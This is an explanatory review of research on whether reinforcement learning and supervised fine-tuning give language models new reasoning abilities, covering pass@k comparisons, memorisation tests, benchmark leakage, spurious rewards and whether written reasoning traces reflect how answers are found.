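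Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where answers must pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the distilled model it was trained from on most versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had tested other models on LiveCodeBench and found that the starting model overtook the trained one when both were given enough attempts, so the outcome evidently depends on the training.

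In a 2025 NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues answered the objection about guessing by pointing to the programming tests, Minerva's complex answers and the solutions they had read. They added a preliminary test of a stronger model, Magistral-medium, which gave the same result. But they summarized their findings more cautiously than in the paper, saying that current gains "rarely expand reasoning boundary". Lucky guesses probably explain much of the crossing on AIME, but they don't explain the one on Minerva well.

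### Training for longer

A typical training run may also stop before the model has explored much. ProRL, a method NVIDIA researchers published in 2025, continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. It keeps a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but periodically replaces that reference so the trained model can keep moving away from its starting point. The team argued that the crossing appears in domains the base model already knows well, and that reinforcement learning can expand reasoning in others. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's reasoning traces through distillation.

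Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProRL, retested the trained models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the starting model's single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the ProRL model was still more accurate than its starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. Across all the tests, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved at least once.

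The 48 gains are some evidence of expansion. Losses were over three times as common, but they may be overstated. On AIME 2024, the starting model scored 93.3% at k = 8,192 and the first ProRL version scored 83.3%, but random guessing would beat both with that many attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that wrongly accepted answers can affect their counts.

ProRL's improvement levelled off after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that the same model improved again when they raised the number of attempts per training problem from 16 to 512. An approach that the model uses in 1% of its attempts has an 85% chance of being absent from a group of 16, but a 0.6% chance with a group of 512. When a correct approach is absent, it can lose probability if other attempts in the group earn rewards.

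This loss of diversity helps explain the crossing, but it may not be the only cause. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its choice of tokens was as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's. Varied tokens don't guarantee varied solutions, though. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL made the model less certain of each next token on average, while its final answers became more uniform.

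### Reinforcement learning without SFT first

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest that SFT is what narrows a model's range. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies at several points during pretraining. They then trained the copies on school-level problems with reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

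Reinforcement learning alone, applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raised single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32. When applied after SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers attribute this to SFT having already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so that reinforcement learning mostly refined those solutions.

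SFT can't have directly caused the crossing in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, because reinforcement learning started from base models there too. But those base models may have seen many worked solutions in mid-training, which could have had a similar effect. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, where the trained model in the invented example above is still 22 points ahead.

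The gains were unreliable for the earliest copies. With an unlucky random seed, a copy saved after 4 billion tokens of pretraining barely improved at k = 1 and got worse at k = 32. The figures above come from successful runs. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining increased the benefit of reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

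Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the choice of problems. They argue that reinforcement learning widens coverage only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Standard mathematics and programming tests leave little room for improvement. In their talk, Yue and colleagues cited this work as a possible way past the limit they had found.

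### Is one success in a thousand an ability?

Whether a fine-tuned model solves more problems than its base model can depend on the number of attempts, k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. But stopping at 32 would miss any case where the base model overtakes the fine-tuned one at a higher k. The point at which the base model catches up also varies by subject. The fine-tuned model in *INFUSER* (2026) stayed ahead up to k = 128 on four mathematics tests, but its base model caught up at k = 4 on BBEH, a test of general reasoning.

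Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau.$$

At k = 1, all values of τ, the minimum success rate required on a problem, count equally. At k = 128, 92% of the weight falls on values below 2%, which is why the base model in the invented example scores so well. With τ set at 20%, that model scores zero and the trained one scores 70%. In a real test on unfamiliar kinds of mathematics problems, the base model solved 14.9% of problems at least 20% of the time, but only 1.1% at least 80% of the time. After training with GRPO, those figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%.

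Cover@τ is a better guide to how useful a model is, but a threshold of 20% excludes rare abilities by definition. Comparing a model's success rate with that of random guessing makes more sense. A success rate of one in a thousand on AIME is no better than guessing. But if one in a thousand of a model's programs passes a thorough set of tests, that is very unlikely to be luck, and suggests that the model has the necessary skills but seldom combines them correctly.

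A model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 0.3% on it, at 95% confidence. The base model may therefore have been able to solve some of the problems it failed in testing, if given more attempts. Similarly, problems that a model seems to have lost the ability to solve during training may only have become harder for it.

Some of the gains from reinforcement learning come on problems that the base model could already solve fairly often. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, when always choosing its most probable next token, answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the base model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct. On these problems, reinforcement learning is clearly better described as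 eliciting an ability the base model already had.

Even so, pass@k can't show whether a model reasons or retrieves. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions of fact. Reinforcement learning helped substantially with up to 64 attempts, but the gap between the base and trained models narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. A model can answer such questions by recall, so a base model that catches up after many attempts may be recalling an answer or working it out.

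## Whether fine-tuned models memorise examples, learn rules, or both

To separate recall from reasoning, some researchers fine-tune a model on problems they generated themselves. They then check whether the model still answers correctly when they alter a problem slightly or leave the most similar examples out of the training data.

### Matching pieces of a calculation

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early case for pattern matching. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with up to four digits per number. It did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it was trained on and failed on larger ones. Training it on every intermediate step didn't change this, and neither did the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000.

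To find out why, the researchers broke each calculation into its steps. Multiplying 7 by 49, for example, means finding 7 × 9 = 63, carrying the 6, finding 7 × 4 = 28 and adding the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. The chains of steps needed for a new problem had appeared in the training data much more often when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the model matches chains it has seen instead of applying a general method. The evidence is only correlational, and problems built from common chains may simply be easier.

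They also argue that errors must accumulate in long calculations. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and a calculation that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability at most $c$ per step. As the number of steps grows, the success rate then falls to at most

$$\frac{c}{c+\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1% and $c$ at 0.1%, that ceiling is 9%. The argument assumes $c$ is tiny because a wrong intermediate number leads to the right answer only by luck. But a model that checks its work can recover in other ways, and if $c$ is 10%, the ceiling is 91%. The argument therefore applies much better to GPT-3 than to models trained to correct themselves.

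### Removing the nearest examples

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment instead of relying on the correlation. They reasoned that removing similar cases should make a model fail if it relies on them, but a model that has learned the rule should still succeed.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such problems, and after training on a random 70% of them, the model solved all the rest. The researchers then started again and removed only the 441 problems in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60, which form a square on a grid of all the problems. More than 95% of the problems remained for training, but the model now failed in the middle of the square. It still succeeded near the edges, where it had trained on close neighbours. When the square was half as wide, GPT-2 solved every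 problem in it. Similar failures appeared in four other tasks, including a word problem about chickens and rabbits, and in the larger models Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

Training the model to write out column addition changed which problems it got wrong. It could now solve 42 + 43, but not 47 + 48, which requires adding 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. Every problem with that step was in the square removed from the training data. Hu and colleagues count this as case-based reasoning too, because the model repeats steps from its training data and can't work out a new one.

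That verdict is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which says a model reasons by rules if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonable training set can easily cover. Column addition needs only 200, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. The model that wrote out its steps seems to have learned the column procedure but not all of the addition table. A person who didn't know 8 + 1 would work it out, so the model's grasp of addition was still shallow, but it no longer relied on similar whole problems.

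The researchers then tried "rule-following fine-tuning", in which the prompt contains a short Python program for column addition and the model learns to quote each line as it carries it out. Llama-2-7B, trained on numbers of up to five digits, got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when it learned from written steps alone. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 examples to exceed 95% on twelve-digit sums. Most of the remaining mistakes were slips, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one.

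A model that adds twelve-digit numbers after training on five-digit ones must be using a general procedure, but the prompt supplied that procedure. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to follow a stated rule reliably, which is easier than discovering the rule from examples. GPT-3.5 also can't have learned to trace programs from 100 examples alone. Hu and his co-authors suggest that models may learn to follow rules in pretraining, in which case much of the gain came from eliciting an ability the model already had.

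### Memorising and generalising at the same time

Both of these studies treat memorising and reasoning as alternatives. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, found that a model can memorise more and reason more as training continues. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which.

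In one of the researchers' puzzles, Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight." Oliver must therefore be a knight, so whatever he says is true. If he were a knave, Jacob's statement would be false if Jacob were a knight and true if Jacob were a knave, which is impossible because knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The researchers changed only Oliver's remark.

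| Version | Oliver's remark | Oliver | Jacob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave" | Knight | Knave |
| One detail changed | "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight" | Knight | Knight |
| Whole remark changed | "If Oliver is a knight then Jacob is a knight" | Knight | Knight |

The same reasoning solves all three versions, but a model that has stored the original answer will get both altered puzzles wrong. The memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves only in their original form:

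$$\text{LiMem} = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}.$$

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and 50 of those 90 after they are altered, its score is 0.4. Unreliability can also raise the score. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each puzzle, original or altered, would score 0.25 without having memorised anything. The score is therefore most informative when it is above 0.25, or higher on training puzzles than on new ones.

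Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, mostly on 1,000 puzzles with the same number of people, and found that the models memorised examples and also learned rules. Memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people, and were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones. But accuracy on new puzzles also rose during training, and training on puzzles with one number of people usually helped the models solve puzzles with other numbers.

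As training went on, Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose, but the model failed a smaller share of the training puzzles it had solved when those puzzles were changed. Both can happen because the score multiplies the share of training puzzles solved by the share of those that the model fails after a change. Suppose a model first solves 20% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those when they are changed, for a score of 0.16. Later it solves all of them and fails 50% when they are changed, for a score of 0.5. It has memorised more puzzles, but it can now also solve the changed versions of a larger share of the puzzles it solved.

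The clearest evidence of generalisation comes from GPT-4o-mini. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning, it solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Random guessing would solve one in 256, and there are about $10^{24}$ such puzzles, so stored answers can't explain the result. The researchers don't rule out that the model learned shortcuts that work only on some puzzles.

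In another of their experiments, which is harder to interpret, Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one person. The researchers suggest that it learned from the parts that were right. But if every number of errors, from one person to all of them, was equally likely, each person's label was right slightly less than half the time, which is less often than random guessing. The training may instead have brought out something the model could already do. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, didn't improve when trained on such data, although it did when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

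### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

All of these results come from supervised training. *Logic-RL* (2025) applied the same memorisation score to reinforcement learning on Knights and Knaves puzzles. It reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new puzzles while memorisation barely rose or fell, whereas rejection fine-tuning gained less accuracy for the same amount of memorisation. The rejection method kept only the shortest correct response to each puzzle, which may have removed useful reasoning.

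The best-known version of this contrast is the slogan that Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used as their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tasks is a card game in which the player must make 24 from four cards. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule. With a king, a 9, a 3 and a 2, the training rule allows 10 + 9 + 3 + 2, while the new rule requires something like (13 − 9) × 3 × 2. In the other task, street navigation, the model trains with compass directions and must then use "left" and "right".

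The researchers first trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal compute for each. The table gives percentage success rates under the new rules. The navigation figures are for single steps.

| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
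| Card game, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model worse in every case, and reinforcement learning improved it. In a separate test, the model trained on routes in New York and then navigated in other cities. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

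But most of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning in the text card game comes from the harm done by SFT, since reinforcement learning gained only 3.5 points. That gain also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. The improvement under the new rule was about 6 points with ten rounds of checking and half a point with one. Reinforcement learning also failed completely when it started from the original model, whose rambling answers earned no rewards, and it couldn't repair a model that had been through too much SFT.

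### What the supervised model had memorised

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reran the card game and added the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They suspected that the models were ignoring the instructions, which never changed during training. To test this, they stated a new rule in the prompt but marked the answers by the old one. On Sokoban, and for one of the two models on the card game, the success rate was close to that on the original task. These models could still solve the puzzles, but they were applying a rule memorised in training rather than recalling memorised answers.

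The researchers fixed this by varying the instructions. In Sokoban, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with four random words in each example and stated what each one meant. The models then did much better with new instructions, and their scores under the old marking fell sharply, as they should when a model follows the new instructions. The planning models that ignored an unchanging domain file may have had the same problem. Varied instructions didn't help with harder puzzles, but adding worked reasoning did. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning.

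Fixed instructions can't explain the whole contrast, though, because Chu and colleagues also used a single rule for reinforcement learning. Several studies cited by Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than SFT does, so it may have been less likely to destroy the model's ability to follow new instructions.

Two other replies support this explanation. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that performance on unfamiliar rules peaked early in SFT and then declined. Reinforcement learning restored much of the lost performance but generally didn't exceed the earlier peak. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) also describes reinforcement learning as recovering lost generalisation without adding new knowledge. In these experiments, reinforcement learning looks better partly because the comparison starts after SFT has already reduced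 generalisation.

### Longer training and fairer comparisons

Replies from 2026 tested mathematics instead of card games. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces. After one pass through the data, the models showed the usual pattern of being much better at mathematics, little better in other subjects and worse at some tasks. But after eight passes, most scores outside mathematics had recovered to above the base model's.

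Repetition itself was part of the reason. For the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Repeating examples improved transfer here, although it is usually thought to encourage memorisation. Only a much more aggressive schedule, with a high learning rate that never fell, caused clear overfitting.

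The researchers also trained models on reasoning traces from the number game Countdown. These traces contain arithmetic but no other mathematics. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B as percentages.

| Test | Base model | After Countdown traces | After mathematics traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 77.8 | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 14.7 | 41.7 | 66.0 |
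| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 43.8 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.1 | 53.0 | 63.3 |

A number game can't have taught the model the geometry or number theory that AIME requires. Either the traces got the model to use knowledge it already had, or they taught it habits such as checking and backtracking that made this knowledge more useful. After the same training, InternLM2.5, an older 20-billion-parameter model, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH-500. Ren and colleagues conclude that weaker models copy the length of the reasoning without learning what makes it work.

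Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that most comparisons give reinforcement learning more data than SFT. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, while SFT used one correct solution. With one solution per problem, SFT on mathematics transferred less well to other subjects than reinforcement learning did. When they gave SFT as many attempts as reinforcement learning used, about 138,000, it transferred equally well. About 98,000 of these attempts ended in wrong answers, but they may have contained useful steps. SFT did better still when 90% of the attempts came from a model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

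The larger data sets also covered more of the 138 solution methods that another language model had identified in the attempts. The rarer methods helped on tasks outside mathematics, which would explain why one solution per problem wasn't enough.

Part of the measured gap in transfer, however, probably has nothing to do with reasoning. One of the SFT models scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. That is well below random guessing, probably because the marking program couldn't parse the model's answers. The best SFT data also came mostly from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, and the worked reasoning in Lin and colleagues' study came from such a model too. As with distillation from R1, SFT may only have passed on what that model had learned through reinforcement learning.

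The debate also covers models that process images. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the generalisation gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in these models largely to the training data, and proposes filtering that data to narrow the gap.

### When the test was in the training data

Reinforcement learning can also appear to improve reasoning when it only helps a model recall leaked answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for leaks by giving models only the beginning of a test problem. When given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, with "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power?", and then gave the right answer, 7, while Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

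The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Given incomplete questions, the Qwen model correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems but only 2% of those in LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model's release. The model had almost certainly seen many of the older problems.

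Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. They found that much of Qwen's apparent gain came from the prompt format. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored lower with the official chat template than without it, and training mostly made up that difference.

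They attribute the rest to a side effect of the training algorithm, GRPO, which stops rewarding changes that move a token's probability too far in one update, typically more than 20% from its old value. For a token with a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and under random rewards their effects roughly cancel out. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the probability rises on average. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever output was already very likely, which on a leaked problem is often the memorised answer.

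The same mechanism would strengthen a good habit too, so it doesn't show that the gain came from memory. Shao and colleagues suggested that the training brought out useful habits, such as reasoning in code. To decide between the explanations, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable gains at most, and these faded on the longer problems. Rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

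This is good evidence that real improvement requires correct rewards, but it doesn't fully rule out Shao and colleagues' explanation. The new problems involve long decimal calculations, so the habits that help with competition mathematics might not help with them. New competition problems are a better test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that spurious rewards improved the same Qwen model only slightly on LiveMathBench, and attributes this small gain to latent abilities such as setting out solutions in a more standard way. The paper also found signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, but none in the LLaMA and OLMo models it tested.

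Leaks may not explain everything, however. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also names Minerva as one of the two tests on which spurious rewards changed Qwen's scores most, yet Qwen could almost never complete a Minerva question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems weren't in Qwen's data, and attributes the effects of random rewards to the limits on each update and the variety of the model's answers. But even with clean training problems, a model could still recall leaked test problems.

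The leaks also weaken some of the evidence for elicitation. Power sampling's large gain on MATH-500 came with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which may have memorised some of the probable answers that the method favours. Its gains on programming problems are harder to explain this way, since the leaks in the table are all in mathematics. The two-token cue is safer evidence because it worked on Olmo 3, whose training data anyone can search.

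## Whether reasoning traces and internal changes show how answers are found

Tests with altered or leaked problems show which answers a model gets right, but researchers have to infer its method. Reasoning traces seem to be more direct evidence, since the model writes out its steps before it answers. Researchers can also compare the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

### Why both sides appeal to the written steps

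DeepSeek's report on R1 highlighted an "aha" in the middle of a trace, as if the model had suddenly realised something. Other researchers have attributed gains in accuracy to behaviours visible in traces, such as checking a result or backtracking. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI how the company's model had solved the unit distance problem, he replied that anyone could look at its chain of thought, and that "the model is reasoning like a human would". The version OpenAI had published was a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model.

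Kambhampati, who compares traces to mumbling, draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of text. If the steps are often wrong when the answer is right, he sees no reason to think the model used them to find the answer. He also told Quanta that it would be much harder for a language model to describe its reasoning step by step before answering than to guess the solution.

This argument conflates three properties of a trace. A trace is valid if its steps correctly derive the answer, causally important if changing it would change the answer, and faithful if it records the computation the network performed. For example, if a student copies an answer and then works out a proof of it, the proof is valid but played no part in finding the answer.

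### Traces from the wrong maze

Natural language is hard to check mechanically, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes. Their group, led by Kambhampati, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest value of

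$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$ and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance from $n$ to the goal. The trace lists every cell that the algorithm adds or closes, so a program can replay it and find the first illegal step.

The researchers then paired each maze with another maze's trace but kept its own correct route as the answer. They also repeated the experiment by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes with the traces in English. The table gives the percentage of new mazes solved. All the training mazes were of the first kind.

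| Model and training | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no traces | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Small model, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no traces | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

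For the small models, training on traces from the wrong maze worked about as well as training on correct ones and far better than training without traces. In another pair of small models, trained on cave-like mazes, the one given correct traces solved 56.2% of new mazes and the one given swapped traces solved 89.1%. Accuracy dipped when the researchers swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped them all. Kambhampati and colleagues take this as a sign that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning. But a swapped trace is still a real search of a similar maze, so learning to predict it may also teach a model how cells on the grid connect.

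Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the route, improved the answers but not the traces. The small model trained on swapped traces solved 99.5% of the familiar mazes, up from 83.3%, but never wrote a valid trace. One model trained on correct traces improved from 40.8% to 63.7% on an unfamiliar kind of maze, while the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

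Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with the others, because training on swapped traces still raised accuracy far above the base model's 1.3%. But training on routes alone raised it slightly more, so swapped traces gave Qwen3-8B no benefit in any of these columns. Correct traces took it from 78.2% to 99.3% on mazes with long corridors. The researchers point out that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems in pretraining, which would explain why it did so well without traces. Their finding that meaningless traces can replace meaningful ones holds for small models with no other training, but they have little evidence that it extends to pretrained models.

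### Correct answers with invalid working

In September 2026, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, again including Kambhampati, ran a similar test on school mathematics in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on iGSM, a generator of word problems that records which quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, each manatee has 18 ilea and 21 salivary glands, and the question is how many organs each marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each manatee has 18 + 21 ≡ 16 organs, and the answer is 21 × 16 ≡ 14. A program checks whether each step uses the right quantities and calculates correctly.

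The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations, always with valid traces. The table shows what happened on longer ones.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (% of problems) | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Correct answer with a valid trace (% of problems) | 98.3 | 77.0 | 39.7 |
| Invalid trace (% of correct answers) | 0.5 | 7.5 | 31.6 |

About 41 of the 59 points lost in the fall from 98.3% to 39.7% are due to wrong answers, so the fall overstates how much the link between traces and answers weakens. The last row is a better measure of that link, which still weakens considerably.

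Of the 750 invalid traces that accompanied correct answers at 23 operations, 352 could not be parsed and 377 used a wrong quantity somewhere. None contained an arithmetic error. The checker rejects a whole trace for one wrong quantity, but some of these errors may be harmless. In the manatee problem, for example, a trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands is invalid, even though both numbers are 21 and the result is the same.

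Swapped traces did not help here. Models trained on them answered 81.7% of problems within the training range, compared with 87.6% for a model trained on answers alone. Partly scrambled traces were much more useful. When the researchers shuffled the words in the first 30% of sentences, no trace passed the checker, yet the model solved 74.9% of 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% for the model without traces. Shuffling the words in every sentence cut that to 4.8%. The sentences left readable evidently helped the model, even though every trace counted as invalid.

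Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces never included unneeded quantities, and that every training question asked for the quantity at the end of the chain. When they kept the text of 20-operation problems but asked about a different quantity, the share of correct answers with unneeded calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra calculations led towards the original question. The model had partly learned a habit of working towards the end of the chain, but over 90% of its correct answers still included only the calculations the new question required.

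### Does the trace cause the answer?

A trace can be invalid and still influence the answer, or valid and have no effect. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure the influence by cutting a trace short after each token and making the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after $k$ tokens of a trace with $T$ tokens, the causal importance is

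$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Suppose the answer has a probability of 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% from then on. The score, in bits, is about 0.27. If the probability is 90% from the first token, the score is zero.

They also test whether the trace is sufficient for the answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the trace with the answer removed, once alongside the question and once alone. If it gives the same answer both times, the trace counts as sufficient. The test is lenient because a trace can pass without containing every step.

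Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the answer was more or less fixed before the model wrote the trace. The researchers then trained the model to answer directly. This did about 5 points better on average than training with traces on tasks where both scores had ended low, but training with traces did 18 points better where either score had ended high. The model seems to rely on traces mainly for tasks where they help.

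Training can also strengthen the weak link between trace and answer. For eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 64 traces from a stronger model, with the final answers removed. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the traces, and accuracy was also higher. Rewarding causal importance or sufficiency directly also raised both scores without reducing accuracy.

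Larger models also produce many reasoning steps that have little effect on their answers. These made up 30% to 60% of the steps on mathematics questions in a 2025 study of open reasoning models, which Quanta describes. The remaining steps did affect the answers.

### When the model no longer needs the trace

In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) tracked how reasoning traces changed during reinforcement learning on questions about school mathematics, programming and common sense. Traces grew longer as accuracy improved, then shrank while accuracy held steady. After training, the models kept their performance when the researchers turned the traces off. The paper gives few exact figures, and many of its questions are multiple choice, which makes them easier to answer without a trace.

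This looks very much like the compilation Kambhampati describes, in which slow, explicit work becomes fast recall, and less like a model that must reason in text every time. But a model could answer without the trace whether it had compiled a procedure or remembered cases, and only the procedure would work on problems unlike those in training. Singh and colleagues found that accuracy in other domains dropped as the traces shrank. That suggests the models were becoming specialised, though they may simply have been forgetting other skills.

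The iGSM model trained without traces had to answer directly. It solved most short problems, but only 24.7% of those with 15 operations and 17.7% of those with 23, barely more than the 15% it would get by always answering zero. A small network can apparently do a few steps of arithmetic internally before it answers, but needs written steps for longer chains. A model that first trained on traces might get further without writing them out, since it could learn to do those steps internally.

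Writing out steps can also make answers worse. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to decide whether statements in propositional logic were true, either directly or after writing a proof. They then tested the models on statements that needed longer proofs than those in training. Writing proofs generally helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. It hurt when the statements were alike and the proofs long, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The models never finished many of the long proofs. The models that answered directly may also have found shortcuts, since a true-or-false answer can depend on a simple statistic, as in Kambhampati's 3-SAT example.

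### What an invalid trace implies

An invalid trace is poor evidence of how the model found its answer. Readers can't rely on the trace alone to learn why a model chose a particular plan, and the iGSM results suggest that traces become less reliable as problems get harder than those in training. This weakens Bubeck's argument that we can see a model's reasoning by reading its trace.

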